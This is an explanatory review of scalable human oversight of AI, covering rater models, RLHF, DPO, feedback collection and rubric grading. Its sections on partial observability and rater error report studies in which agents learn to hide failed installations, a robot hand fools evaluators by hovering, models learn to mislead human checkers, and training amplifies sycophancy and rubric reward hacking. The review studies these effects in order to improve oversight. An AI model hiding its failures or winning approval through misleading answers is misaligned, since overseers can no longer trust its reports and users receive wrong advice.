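# Scalable human oversight of AI systems: theory, learning methods, feedback collection and interfaces

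## What it means to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people examine what the system produces or does, and that their judgements affect how developers train the system, whether they release it, or whether a particular action goes ahead. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds such judgements at every stage of the work of making AI systems behave as people want. People curate the training data, express preferences between outputs, audit the finished system and supervise it while it carries out tasks.

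All of this assumes that the people overseeing an AI system can read and check its output. AI systems now produce far more than anyone can read, and some of it is too hard for the reader to check. Research on scalable oversight is about how to oversee AI systems under these conditions.

A small example shows most of the problem of overseeing an AI system. A patient asks an AI assistant about living with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The assistant answers in forty fluent sentences, and all but one are true. In the twenty-seventh, it wrongly states that ibuprofen is a safe painkiller to take with warfarin. Someone has to notice this error, which is dangerous because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

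### How a judgement changes a model

An AI assistant of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set those numbers by training the network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as something that chooses. For an input *x* (the warfarin question), the policy π assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible output *y*, and the reply the patient sees is one draw from those probabilities. An agent, a system that runs programs or operates websites, can be described the same way, but its outputs are actions. Further training adjusts the numbers so that good outputs become more probable.

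Supervised fine-tuning does this with examples. People write good answers, and training raises the probability that the policy will produce them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, notes that demonstrations are fairly expensive to write and contain no comparison between a better answer and a worse one. A hundred excellent warfarin answers give the policy no direct indication of how bad the ibuprofen sentence is.

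Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy with scores called rewards. The policy produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and over many rounds the algorithm shifts probability towards outputs with higher rewards. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for instance by running tests on code. No such program exists for most of what people ask of an assistant, so the reward has to come from human raters, usually through a reward model that predicts their judgments. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

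Training makes the policy better at whatever earns reward, including answers that raters approve by mistake. If raters approve the warfarin answer, training makes similar answers more likely. Shah and colleagues give length as a documented example, since reward models tend to score longer responses higher even when they are no better. Raters may have been rewarding informativeness, which often goes with length, or tired raters may have been using length as a shortcut. Either way, the policy can gain reward by padding its responses.

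### The path of one judgement

Several steps lie between an output and its effect on training, and the false sentence can escape correction at any of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind that is similar enough to the warfarin case to estimate how often this happens at each step.

Someone first selects the output to check, then decides how to show it to raters. The researchers sampled 1,918 items from a realistic spread of replies by Gemini, Google's assistant. If a sample contained no medical questions, even good raters would never see the ibuprofen sentence. Each item consisted of a user's prompt, the reply and one target sentence from that reply. The team used single sentences because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for them, but this choice also changes the rater's job. A rater shown only the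 twenty-seventh sentence has to judge that sentence, without having to find the problem among all forty.

The judges were paid study participants from the website Prolific, and the researchers had not picked them for skill at checking facts. They could search the web before choosing one of five labels, such as "Accurate", "Disputed" and "Unsupported", or stating that they could not confidently assess the sentence. For scoring, the researchers collapsed the labels into accurate and inaccurate. Individual judges agreed with the reference label 75.1% of the time.

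The researchers had about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and taking the most common one raised accuracy to 80.6%. If five raters each had an independent 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence, their majority would be correct roughly 90% of the time. How the team handled ties may explain a little of the shortfall, but most of it probably comes from sentences that mislead many raters in the same direction. Extra ratings do not remove this kind of systematic error.

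The last step is to use the combined judgement. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes oversight as a training method, which should make honesty the policy's best strategy, from oversight as a check that catches false statements or bad actions while the model is in use. Training on the ibuprofen error would make similar errors rarer, while a check could stop this answer before the patient reads it. Developers also use judgements to measure how good a model is, which is closest to what Jain and colleagues were doing.

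The reference labels in that experiment also came from people, who were higher-quality raters than the participants. In practice, the "ground truth", or the label experimenters treat as correct when checking everyone else's answers, is often a more careful human judgement.

### Two meanings of "scalable"

The participants in that study got through about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, one person would need more than an hour and a half to check the warfarin answer, and gathering 5.5 opinions on each sentence would take nearly nine hours of work. Checking every answer this way is infeasible for an assistant that writes a million such answers a day.

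*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out scalable oversight as a research problem in response to this shortage of human time. In its definition, the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has some way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but cannot evaluate it often. The system then behaves badly because it extrapolates from too few samples. The paper's example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer cares about how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug would do well on this check even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection.

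This problem can arise even when the robot is no cleverer than its owner. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying it as a learning problem in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and must learn which easily observed signs predict the reward, and when. For a first experiment, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, and seeing whether the agent still learned nearly as fast as it did when it saw every reward.

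*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most ...". The supervision can consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Giving raters more time may not help. A rater who knows no pharmacology can read the twenty-seventh sentence ten times and still be unable to judge it. The rater can at least look up ibuprofen, which isn't possible for a new scientific claim that no reference work covers. Much AI-written research has the same problem, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that when models are trained on such research, human approval does not indicate that it is correct.

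Jan Leike, who ran experiments on these methods at OpenAI, prefers to think about hard tasks rather than smart systems. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer the supervisor cannot determine, such as whether a statement is true or whether a human came to harm during an agent's long series of actions. Without the right answers, it is also hard to know whether an oversight method is working.

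The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) groups the cost of frequent human evaluation together with the complexity of what people have to evaluate. The two problems can overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI-written legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers could check in principle, but so slowly that even one judgement would be prohibitively expensive. The remedies still differ, because hiring ten times as many raters is a sensible way to handle more evaluations but does very little to make a difficult evaluation easier.

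Work on the two has also been uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side and reports no known literature on how *human* oversight could cope with large volumes of AI output, such as the programs and test results that accumulate when AI systems do AI research. Jain and colleagues, for example, studied how to split a rating job between people and an AI rater, which reduces the human workload but is different from helping people themselves keep pace.

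Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to strengthen a person's ability to judge, because "scalable oversight" may also refer to covering a large number of inputs, as Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote. Shah and colleagues define the aim strictly, as feedback on an output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons the AI system had for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Nobody is in that position, so the definition is an ideal to approach and cannot be used directly as a test.

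There is also no clear consensus on which methods belong to the field. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI alignment, acknowledges this and includes techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks, in training or in deployment.

### Where human supervision runs short

Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. The examples here are illustrations of each.

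- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: a rater gives a mediocre answer a high score because the one before it was terrible.
- Plural and contested values: two raters agree on every fact in an answer about assisted dying and disagree about whether it is a good answer.
- Limited attention and throughput: a reviewer who has approved two hundred harmless items in a row skims the next one, which is harmful.
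- Limited counterfactual reasoning: a rater approves an assistant's investment advice without being able to work out how the user would have fared with different advice.
- Expertise-limited verification: a rater reads a computer program and cannot tell whether it will run.

Psychologists have long known about some of these distortions. In the companion workshop paper *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it, and to irrelevant alternatives that shift people's preferences. They argue that the same distortions contaminate the feedback behind production AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied psychological findings about them to judgements of open-ended text.

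The attention problem gets worse when the system acts as well as writes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until their review becomes reflexive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a supervisor has to follow the agent's reasoning, plans and tool use at once.

Adding raters relieves only some of these bottlenecks. It increases throughput but does not correct a bias that the raters share, and where people differ over values, a majority vote returns the majority's values and hides the disagreement. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda therefore narrows its main problem by assuming that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know. The warfarin answer fits that assumption because ibuprofen is a bad idea for this patient whatever the rater's values. A rater would mainly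 go wrong by overlooking the ibuprofen sentence, which is the twenty-seventh of forty, or by lacking the expertise to recognize the problem.

### Four lines of research

Theorists study when a limited judge can correctly evaluate the work of a stronger system. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. An opponent with a reason to find fault could point the judge to the ibuprofen sentence, leaving one claim to check instead of forty. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

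Researchers who work on learning algorithms study how the policy should change in response to human judgements, which are few and sometimes wrong. A thumbs-down on the whole warfarin answer lowers the probability of its thirty-nine true sentences as well as the false one. A mark on the false sentence alone provides much more information, if the algorithm can use it.

Collecting judgements requires deciding who should judge which outputs and how to combine their answers when they disagree. One pharmacist's judgement may be more useful than those of five members of the public on sentence twenty-seven, but not worth the extra expense on most of the other thirty-nine sentences.

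Interface designers ask what a rater should see and do on screen to judge well. They decide whether the warfarin answer appears whole or one sentence at a time, whether search results appear beside it, and whether the rater sees an AI checker's assessment before giving a verdict.

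## What a human judgement tells us: mathematical models of the rater

A rater reads two answers to the warfarin question and picks the second. The choice is some evidence that the second answer is better, though the rater may have skimmed or had no strong view. To learn from thousands of such choices, developers need a model of the rater, which is a formula for how likely a person is to choose each answer, given how good the answers are. They can then use the formula to estimate the answers' quality from the choices.

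### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of this work relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its original purpose, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), was to rank competitors in sports. Each answer has a hidden number, its reward *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

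P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Conversely, if 73% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

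Adding 10 to every reward would leave all of these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that answer A is better than answer B by 1, but not whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

Many versions of the formula multiply the gap by β, which represents how consistent the rater is. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows the rater comes closer to always picking the better answer. With a gap of 1, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 62% of the time and a rater with β = 2 does so 88% of the time. Comparisons alone cannot show whether the rater is consistent or the difference in quality is large, because only the product of β and the gap affects the choice. Researchers often set β to 1.

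In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people giving feedback on routes through small grid worlds to study what happens when that guess is wrong. They found that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. To see why, suppose a rater picks the answer that is worse by 1. If β is 1, this should happen 27% of the time, so the mistake counts only a little against the true rewards. If the algorithm wrongly takes β to be 5, it should happen 0.7% of the time, so the algorithm almost rules out the true rewards.

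The formula also implies that raters make most of their mistakes on close calls. This may not be true, since a tired rater can also click the wrong button on an easy pair. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Christiano and colleagues simulated raters in 2017, in the work that modern RLHF builds on, they flipped 10% of the labels regardless of the gap between the two options.

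### Reading other kinds of feedback as choices

People do more than compare. They give scores, write model answers, correct mistakes and switch machines off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover all of these. An algorithm needs to know which options the person was choosing from, and which behaviour of the system each option corresponds to. The probability of choosing option *c* is then

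P(*c*) = e^(β·*r*(*c*)) / (the sum of e^(β·*r*(*c*′)) over every available option *c*′)

where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that goes with *c*. When there are only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

| Feedback | Options the person had | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on the screen | The chosen output is better |
| Approval or disapproval | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The output was better, or worse, than the person expected |
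| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The demonstrated behaviour is better than the alternatives |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The changed behaviour is better than what other changes would have produced |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving the system alone | Stopping at that moment is better than carrying on |

Pressing the off switch, the least obvious case, amounts to choosing what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still, over what it was about to do. If carrying on would be worth 2 less than stopping, a person with β = 1 presses the switch 88% of the time. Leaving the robot alone is likewise evidence that carrying on is fine, but only if the person was watching.

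Scores pose a different problem. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a system based on how well it did compared with their expectations, so a thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was good. For ratings from 1 to 10, Metz and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the number directly, without using the choice formula.

A single score can also leave out most of what the rater noticed. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on machine-written text, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that praises Portuguese food as the best in the world but is translated into English as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A rater could give the translation a score of 0.7, or could mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. The marks are much more useful for fixing the translation, but they take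 longer to collect.

The list of options matters because the algorithm learns from what the person did *not* choose. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A person who wanted that would have said "do not move", so the formula includes that instruction among the options. The inference can be wrong if the list of options is wrong. Suppose a patient corrects a spelling mistake in the warfarin answer and leaves the ibuprofen sentence alone. An algorithm that counts every possible edit as an option will infer that the patient approved of that sentence, even if the patient never thought about it.

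Demonstrations are not always the most informative feedback, even though each one selects a single behaviour out of a huge number. In their simulations, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful early on and comparisons most useful later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depends on β, which represents how consistently the person chooses better options. An inconsistent person choosing among thousands of routes will probably pick one that reveals little, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, and either choice is informative.

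The algorithm combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which treats the judgements as independent given the true rewards. If five raters share a misconception, the algorithm therefore counts it as five separate pieces of evidence.

### What the model takes for granted

Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The usual way of learning from comparisons has three premises:

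- The rater sees everything that matters about the output.
- The rater's errors are random, so they do not lean consistently towards one kind of answer.
- All the raters share one standard of what is good.

When these hold, more data makes estimates more precise. If raters truly prefer A 73% of the time, a sample of 100 comparisons will usually put the figure between 64% and 82%, and a sample of 10,000 between 72% and 74%. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every course of action up to a constant, which is all an algorithm needs to find the best policy. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one reward gap, so the full set of probabilities determines all the gaps.

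### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues then drop the assumption that the rater sees everything. In their main example, an AI agent is installing CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The agent can try the installation normally, skip it, or try it with a command that hides any errors. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or failed and hid the failure.

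In a made-up example of how this goes wrong, skipping the step is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees a silent log and suspects a hidden failure with probability 10% values the log at 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.3. That is 1.7 higher than the value of a visible error, so the rater prefers the silent log 85% of the time. A rater who could see everything would prefer the visible error to the hidden failure 73% of the time. Training on the first rater's judgements teaches the agent to hide its failures, as long as the rater's probability of a hidden failure is below two-thirds.

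Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy gains approval by making the rater overestimate it. Their definition does not require intent to deceive. A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If the rater assumes that a silent log means the agent did no work, the agent learns to print long, tedious logs to show that it worked, even though the user would rather not have them. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

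When what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the policy the rater approves of most is not the truly best one, that policy provably must have at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, so collecting more does not help.

A model of what the rater believes might help. Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact probabilities that a simulated rater assigned to each explanation of the log. In four toy cases, standard training never found the best policy. Training with the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no algorithm could learn from the rater's choices how much worse it is to suppress them.

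Nobody has such a table of beliefs for a real rater. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of a few features that the rater cares about. Its starting point is a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and evaluators watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. Standard training rewards the hovering because the evaluators approved of it. If the algorithm accounts for their belief that the hand was grasping the ball, it can credit the approval to grasping instead.

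Lang and Forré also work out when such feedback is sufficient. Suppose a rater cares about whether code is tidy and whether it works, but always believes that tidy code works and messy code is broken. The rater's feedback then reveals only the combined value of the two features. If the rater also sees some examples that they believe to be tidy but broken, the feedback can reveal the value of each feature separately. In general, the rater's beliefs have to vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate these beliefs, but the paper is purely theoretical, and whether the estimates would be good enough is an open question.

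### When most raters believe something false

A rater can see the whole output and still be wrong. Suppose that 70% of raters believe ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and prefer the answer that recommends it. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the dangerous answer. Increasing the number of ratings from a hundred to a million reduces the random error in the estimate of that gap, but does not correct the raters' systematic error.

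Training then amplifies the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of training that multiplies each output's probability by e^(*k*·reward) and then rescales, where *k* is how hard the developers optimize. If the policy originally recommends ibuprofen in 20% of its answers, the reward gap of 0.85 raises that to 37% when *k* = 1 and to 76% when *k* = 3, which is more than the share of raters who held the false belief.

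They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They show that with light optimization, and raters who fit the Bradley-Terry model, sycophancy rises on a question if the average log-odds favour the agreeing answers over the correcting ones. A few errors that nearly every rater spots can therefore outweigh many that a small majority misses. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 1% do. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the total is negative and training reduces sycophancy, even though the agreeing answer won nine times out of ten.

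Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophantic responses, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses had the higher average reward. Selecting the top-scoring response from increasingly large batches increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the experiment measured only the reward models, it doesn't establish how much of this bias came from errors by the human raters.

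In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave participants three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers on a reading-comprehension task and a programming task were correct. After RLHF the models were no better at either task, but the rate at which participants approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

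*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that systematic errors can come from distressing working conditions as well as from false beliefs. If many raters share these conditions, their judgements shift together, and averaging does not remove the shift. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect. A company that checks quality by looking for raters who disagree with their colleagues would not notice the shift, because the affected raters agree with each other.

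### When raters want different things

Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an imagined chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Its users rate whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. On average the information is worth +1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the algorithm infers that leaving it out is better by 1.39.

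The algorithm never sees who made each comparison, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, so it ignores how strongly users care. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover an option's average value across users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is still correct if the hidden differences act like independent noise of the same size on every option, but it goes wrong when some options matter far more to some people than to others. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences to sway the result.

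The average may not be the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Pairwise comparisons can also hide opposed groups of raters. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as if everyone found the answers equally good. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify such groups, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In this example, complete rankings would reveal the two groups.

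*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting the mildest differences. In the samples of disagreements that the researchers read, over 75% involved matters such as length, level of detail or an ambiguous question. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sample from one dataset and 24% from the other. Standard reward models still scored one answer above the other by about as much on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

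Both papers propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the algorithm which was which. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that people design to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted ranges, and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so 13.4% of the time. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement on jailbreaks depended on using the bottom of the range, because judging answers by the averages of the same ranges raised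 the rate to 32.1%.

Zhang and colleagues used ranges to detect which pairs raters would disagree on. Their best models improved on standard ones but were still weak detectors. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.62 and 0.65 on the two datasets, while standard models scored slightly below chance.

### Modelling unreliable raters

Other proposals try to work out how far to trust each judgement. The simplest estimates β instead of assuming it. Ghosal and colleagues did this by first asking people to pursue a known goal and seeing how often they strayed from it. In simulations, the estimate helped even when people had certain systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not when they were over-optimistic about what would happen. In a study with seven real people, it improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with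 slippery controls, but made little difference to learning from easy comparisons.

The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's true values, given the rater's knowledge and judgement. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than reward models from existing methods did.

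Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

It is also possible to give each rater a separate reliability score. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which rater *k* reports the judgement that the Bradley-Terry model predicts with probability *q* and the reverse otherwise:

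P(A preferred to B) = *q*·σ(gap) + (1 − *q*)·σ(−gap)

With a gap of 2, a rater with *q* = 0.9 picks the better answer 80% of the time. A rater with *q* = 0.5 provides no information. A rater with *q* = 0.1 is usually wrong, but the algorithm can reverse their answers, which makes them almost as useful as correct ones. Crowd-BT (2013) uses this formula to identify malicious raters and correct for them.

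However, the formula gives the same predictions if we replace every *q* with 1 − *q* and reverse every reward gap. We can therefore tell from the data that there are two camps, but not which one is right. Assuming that most raters are reliable usually identifies the right camp, but on the ibuprofen question it would lead the algorithm to treat the pharmacist as malicious. To know which camp is right, we need outside information, such as a set of questions with known answers.

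Judgements could also be weighted by the raters' own confidence, though AISI lists whether this would improve training as an open question. For the ibuprofen sentence, it would help only if the raters who are wrong are less confident than those who are right.

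## Training a model on judgements

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the warfarin question. Answer A warns the patient against ibuprofen, answer B recommends it, and 73 of the raters prefer A. To improve a policy using such choices, developers usually fit a reward model to them, then adjust the policy to increase the reward its answers receive.

### Fitting the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual set-up. The reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

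loss = −ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other one, and large when it has them the wrong way round.

If the model scores both answers 0, the loss is 0.69 on every comparison. If it scores A 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 on the 73 comparisons that A won and 1.31 on the 27 that it lost, which averages 0.58. Raising the gap to 2 increases the average to 0.67, because the loss on the 27 comparisons that A lost becomes so large. The average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which is what the Bradley-Terry model gives for a 73% preference, so let *r*(A) = 1 and *r*(B) = 0.

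A simple calculation is enough to find that gap. Developers train a network because it can also score answers that nobody has compared, and the policy will produce millions of them.

### Moving the policy, but not too far

A policy trained on reward alone would end up giving whichever answer the reward model scores highest, every time. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, π_ref:

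average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) over the new policy's own outputs. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to outputs that the old one rarely produced. λ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on outputs like the ones it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse into a single high-scoring reply.

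Suppose answer A has a reward of 1, answer B has a reward of 0, and λ = 1. The starting policy gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so it has an average reward of 0.40 and no penalty. A policy that always gave A would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92, for a net score of 0.08. The best policy gives A 64% of the time, with an average reward of 0.64, a penalty of 0.12 and a net score of 0.52. If the developers halve λ, the best share of A rises to 83%.

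These shares come from a general formula for the best policy:

π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 1, answer A gets 0.4 × e = 1.09 and answer B gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so *Z* is 1.69 and A's probability is 1.09/1.69, or 64%. Shapira and colleagues analysed this idealized form of training, using 1/λ to measure how hard the developers optimize.

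For a real model, *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead approach the best policy gradually. They draw replies from the current policy, score them, subtract the drift penalty and shift the probabilities by a limited amount at each step.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular recent variant, scores each reply relative to the others in its group, which all answer the same prompt. For example, the starting policy might produce the replies A, B, B and B, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean (0.25) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43), so A gets +1.73 and each copy of B gets −0.58. The update then makes A more likely and B less likely. If all four replies had earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from that prompt. *Rubric Dropout*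 (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with 16 replies per prompt.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + λ ln *Z*(*x*)

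In the example, answer A went from 40% to 64%, and ln(0.64/0.4) is about 0.48. Answer B went from 60% to 36%, which gives −0.52. Adding ln *Z* = 0.52 to both recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The awkward term *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

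loss = −ln σ(λ ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − λ ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

This loss contains only the two policies and the raters' choices. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to comparisons that the current policy gets wrong. At the start, every comparison has a weight of 0.5, so the 73 choices of A outweigh the 27 choices of B. When the policy gives answer A 64% of the time, each choice of A has a weight of 0.27 and each choice of B a weight of 0.73. The two sides then balance, and training stops at the same policy as before.

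DPO does not need a reward model, reinforcement learning or new replies generated during training. It also does not need a value function, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the components RLHF has to train. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Raters' errors affect DPO just as they affect RLHF. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new kinds of answer that the policy gives during training.

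### Where the reward comes from

The comparisons used for reward can come from an AI rater instead of people. The rater follows written principles such as "prefer the answer less likely to injure the patient". People write the principles but do not judge individual answers. This makes it practical to collect a hundred thousand comparisons, but any kind of flaw that the rater consistently misses will affect the whole set.

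A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, each with a weight, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula: add the weights of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, then divide by the total weight. A rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

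| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains the need for regular blood tests | 3 |
| Explains which foods affect warfarin | 2 |
| Is clearly organized | 1 |
| Calls ibuprofen safe | −4 |

An answer that does all four of these things earns 6/10, or 0.6. If the policy deletes the ibuprofen sentence, the answer earns 1.0. An answer that never mentions painkillers also earns 1.0, even though it does little to help a patient with a headache.

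In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward by testing code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the method as highly effective in both coding and mathematics.

Leading companies rarely publish their full recipes, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they mix these sources. Automatic checks provide the reward when an answer is checkable. Yang and colleagues describe rubrics with an AI grader as a standard method for tasks such as medical advice. Reward models trained on comparisons are also still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that covers today's reasoning models, presents RLHF with PPO, a reward model and a drift penalty.

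Cost affects the choice of grader. Yang and colleagues graded every reply during training with a model 20 times cheaper than the stronger one they used for occasional checks.

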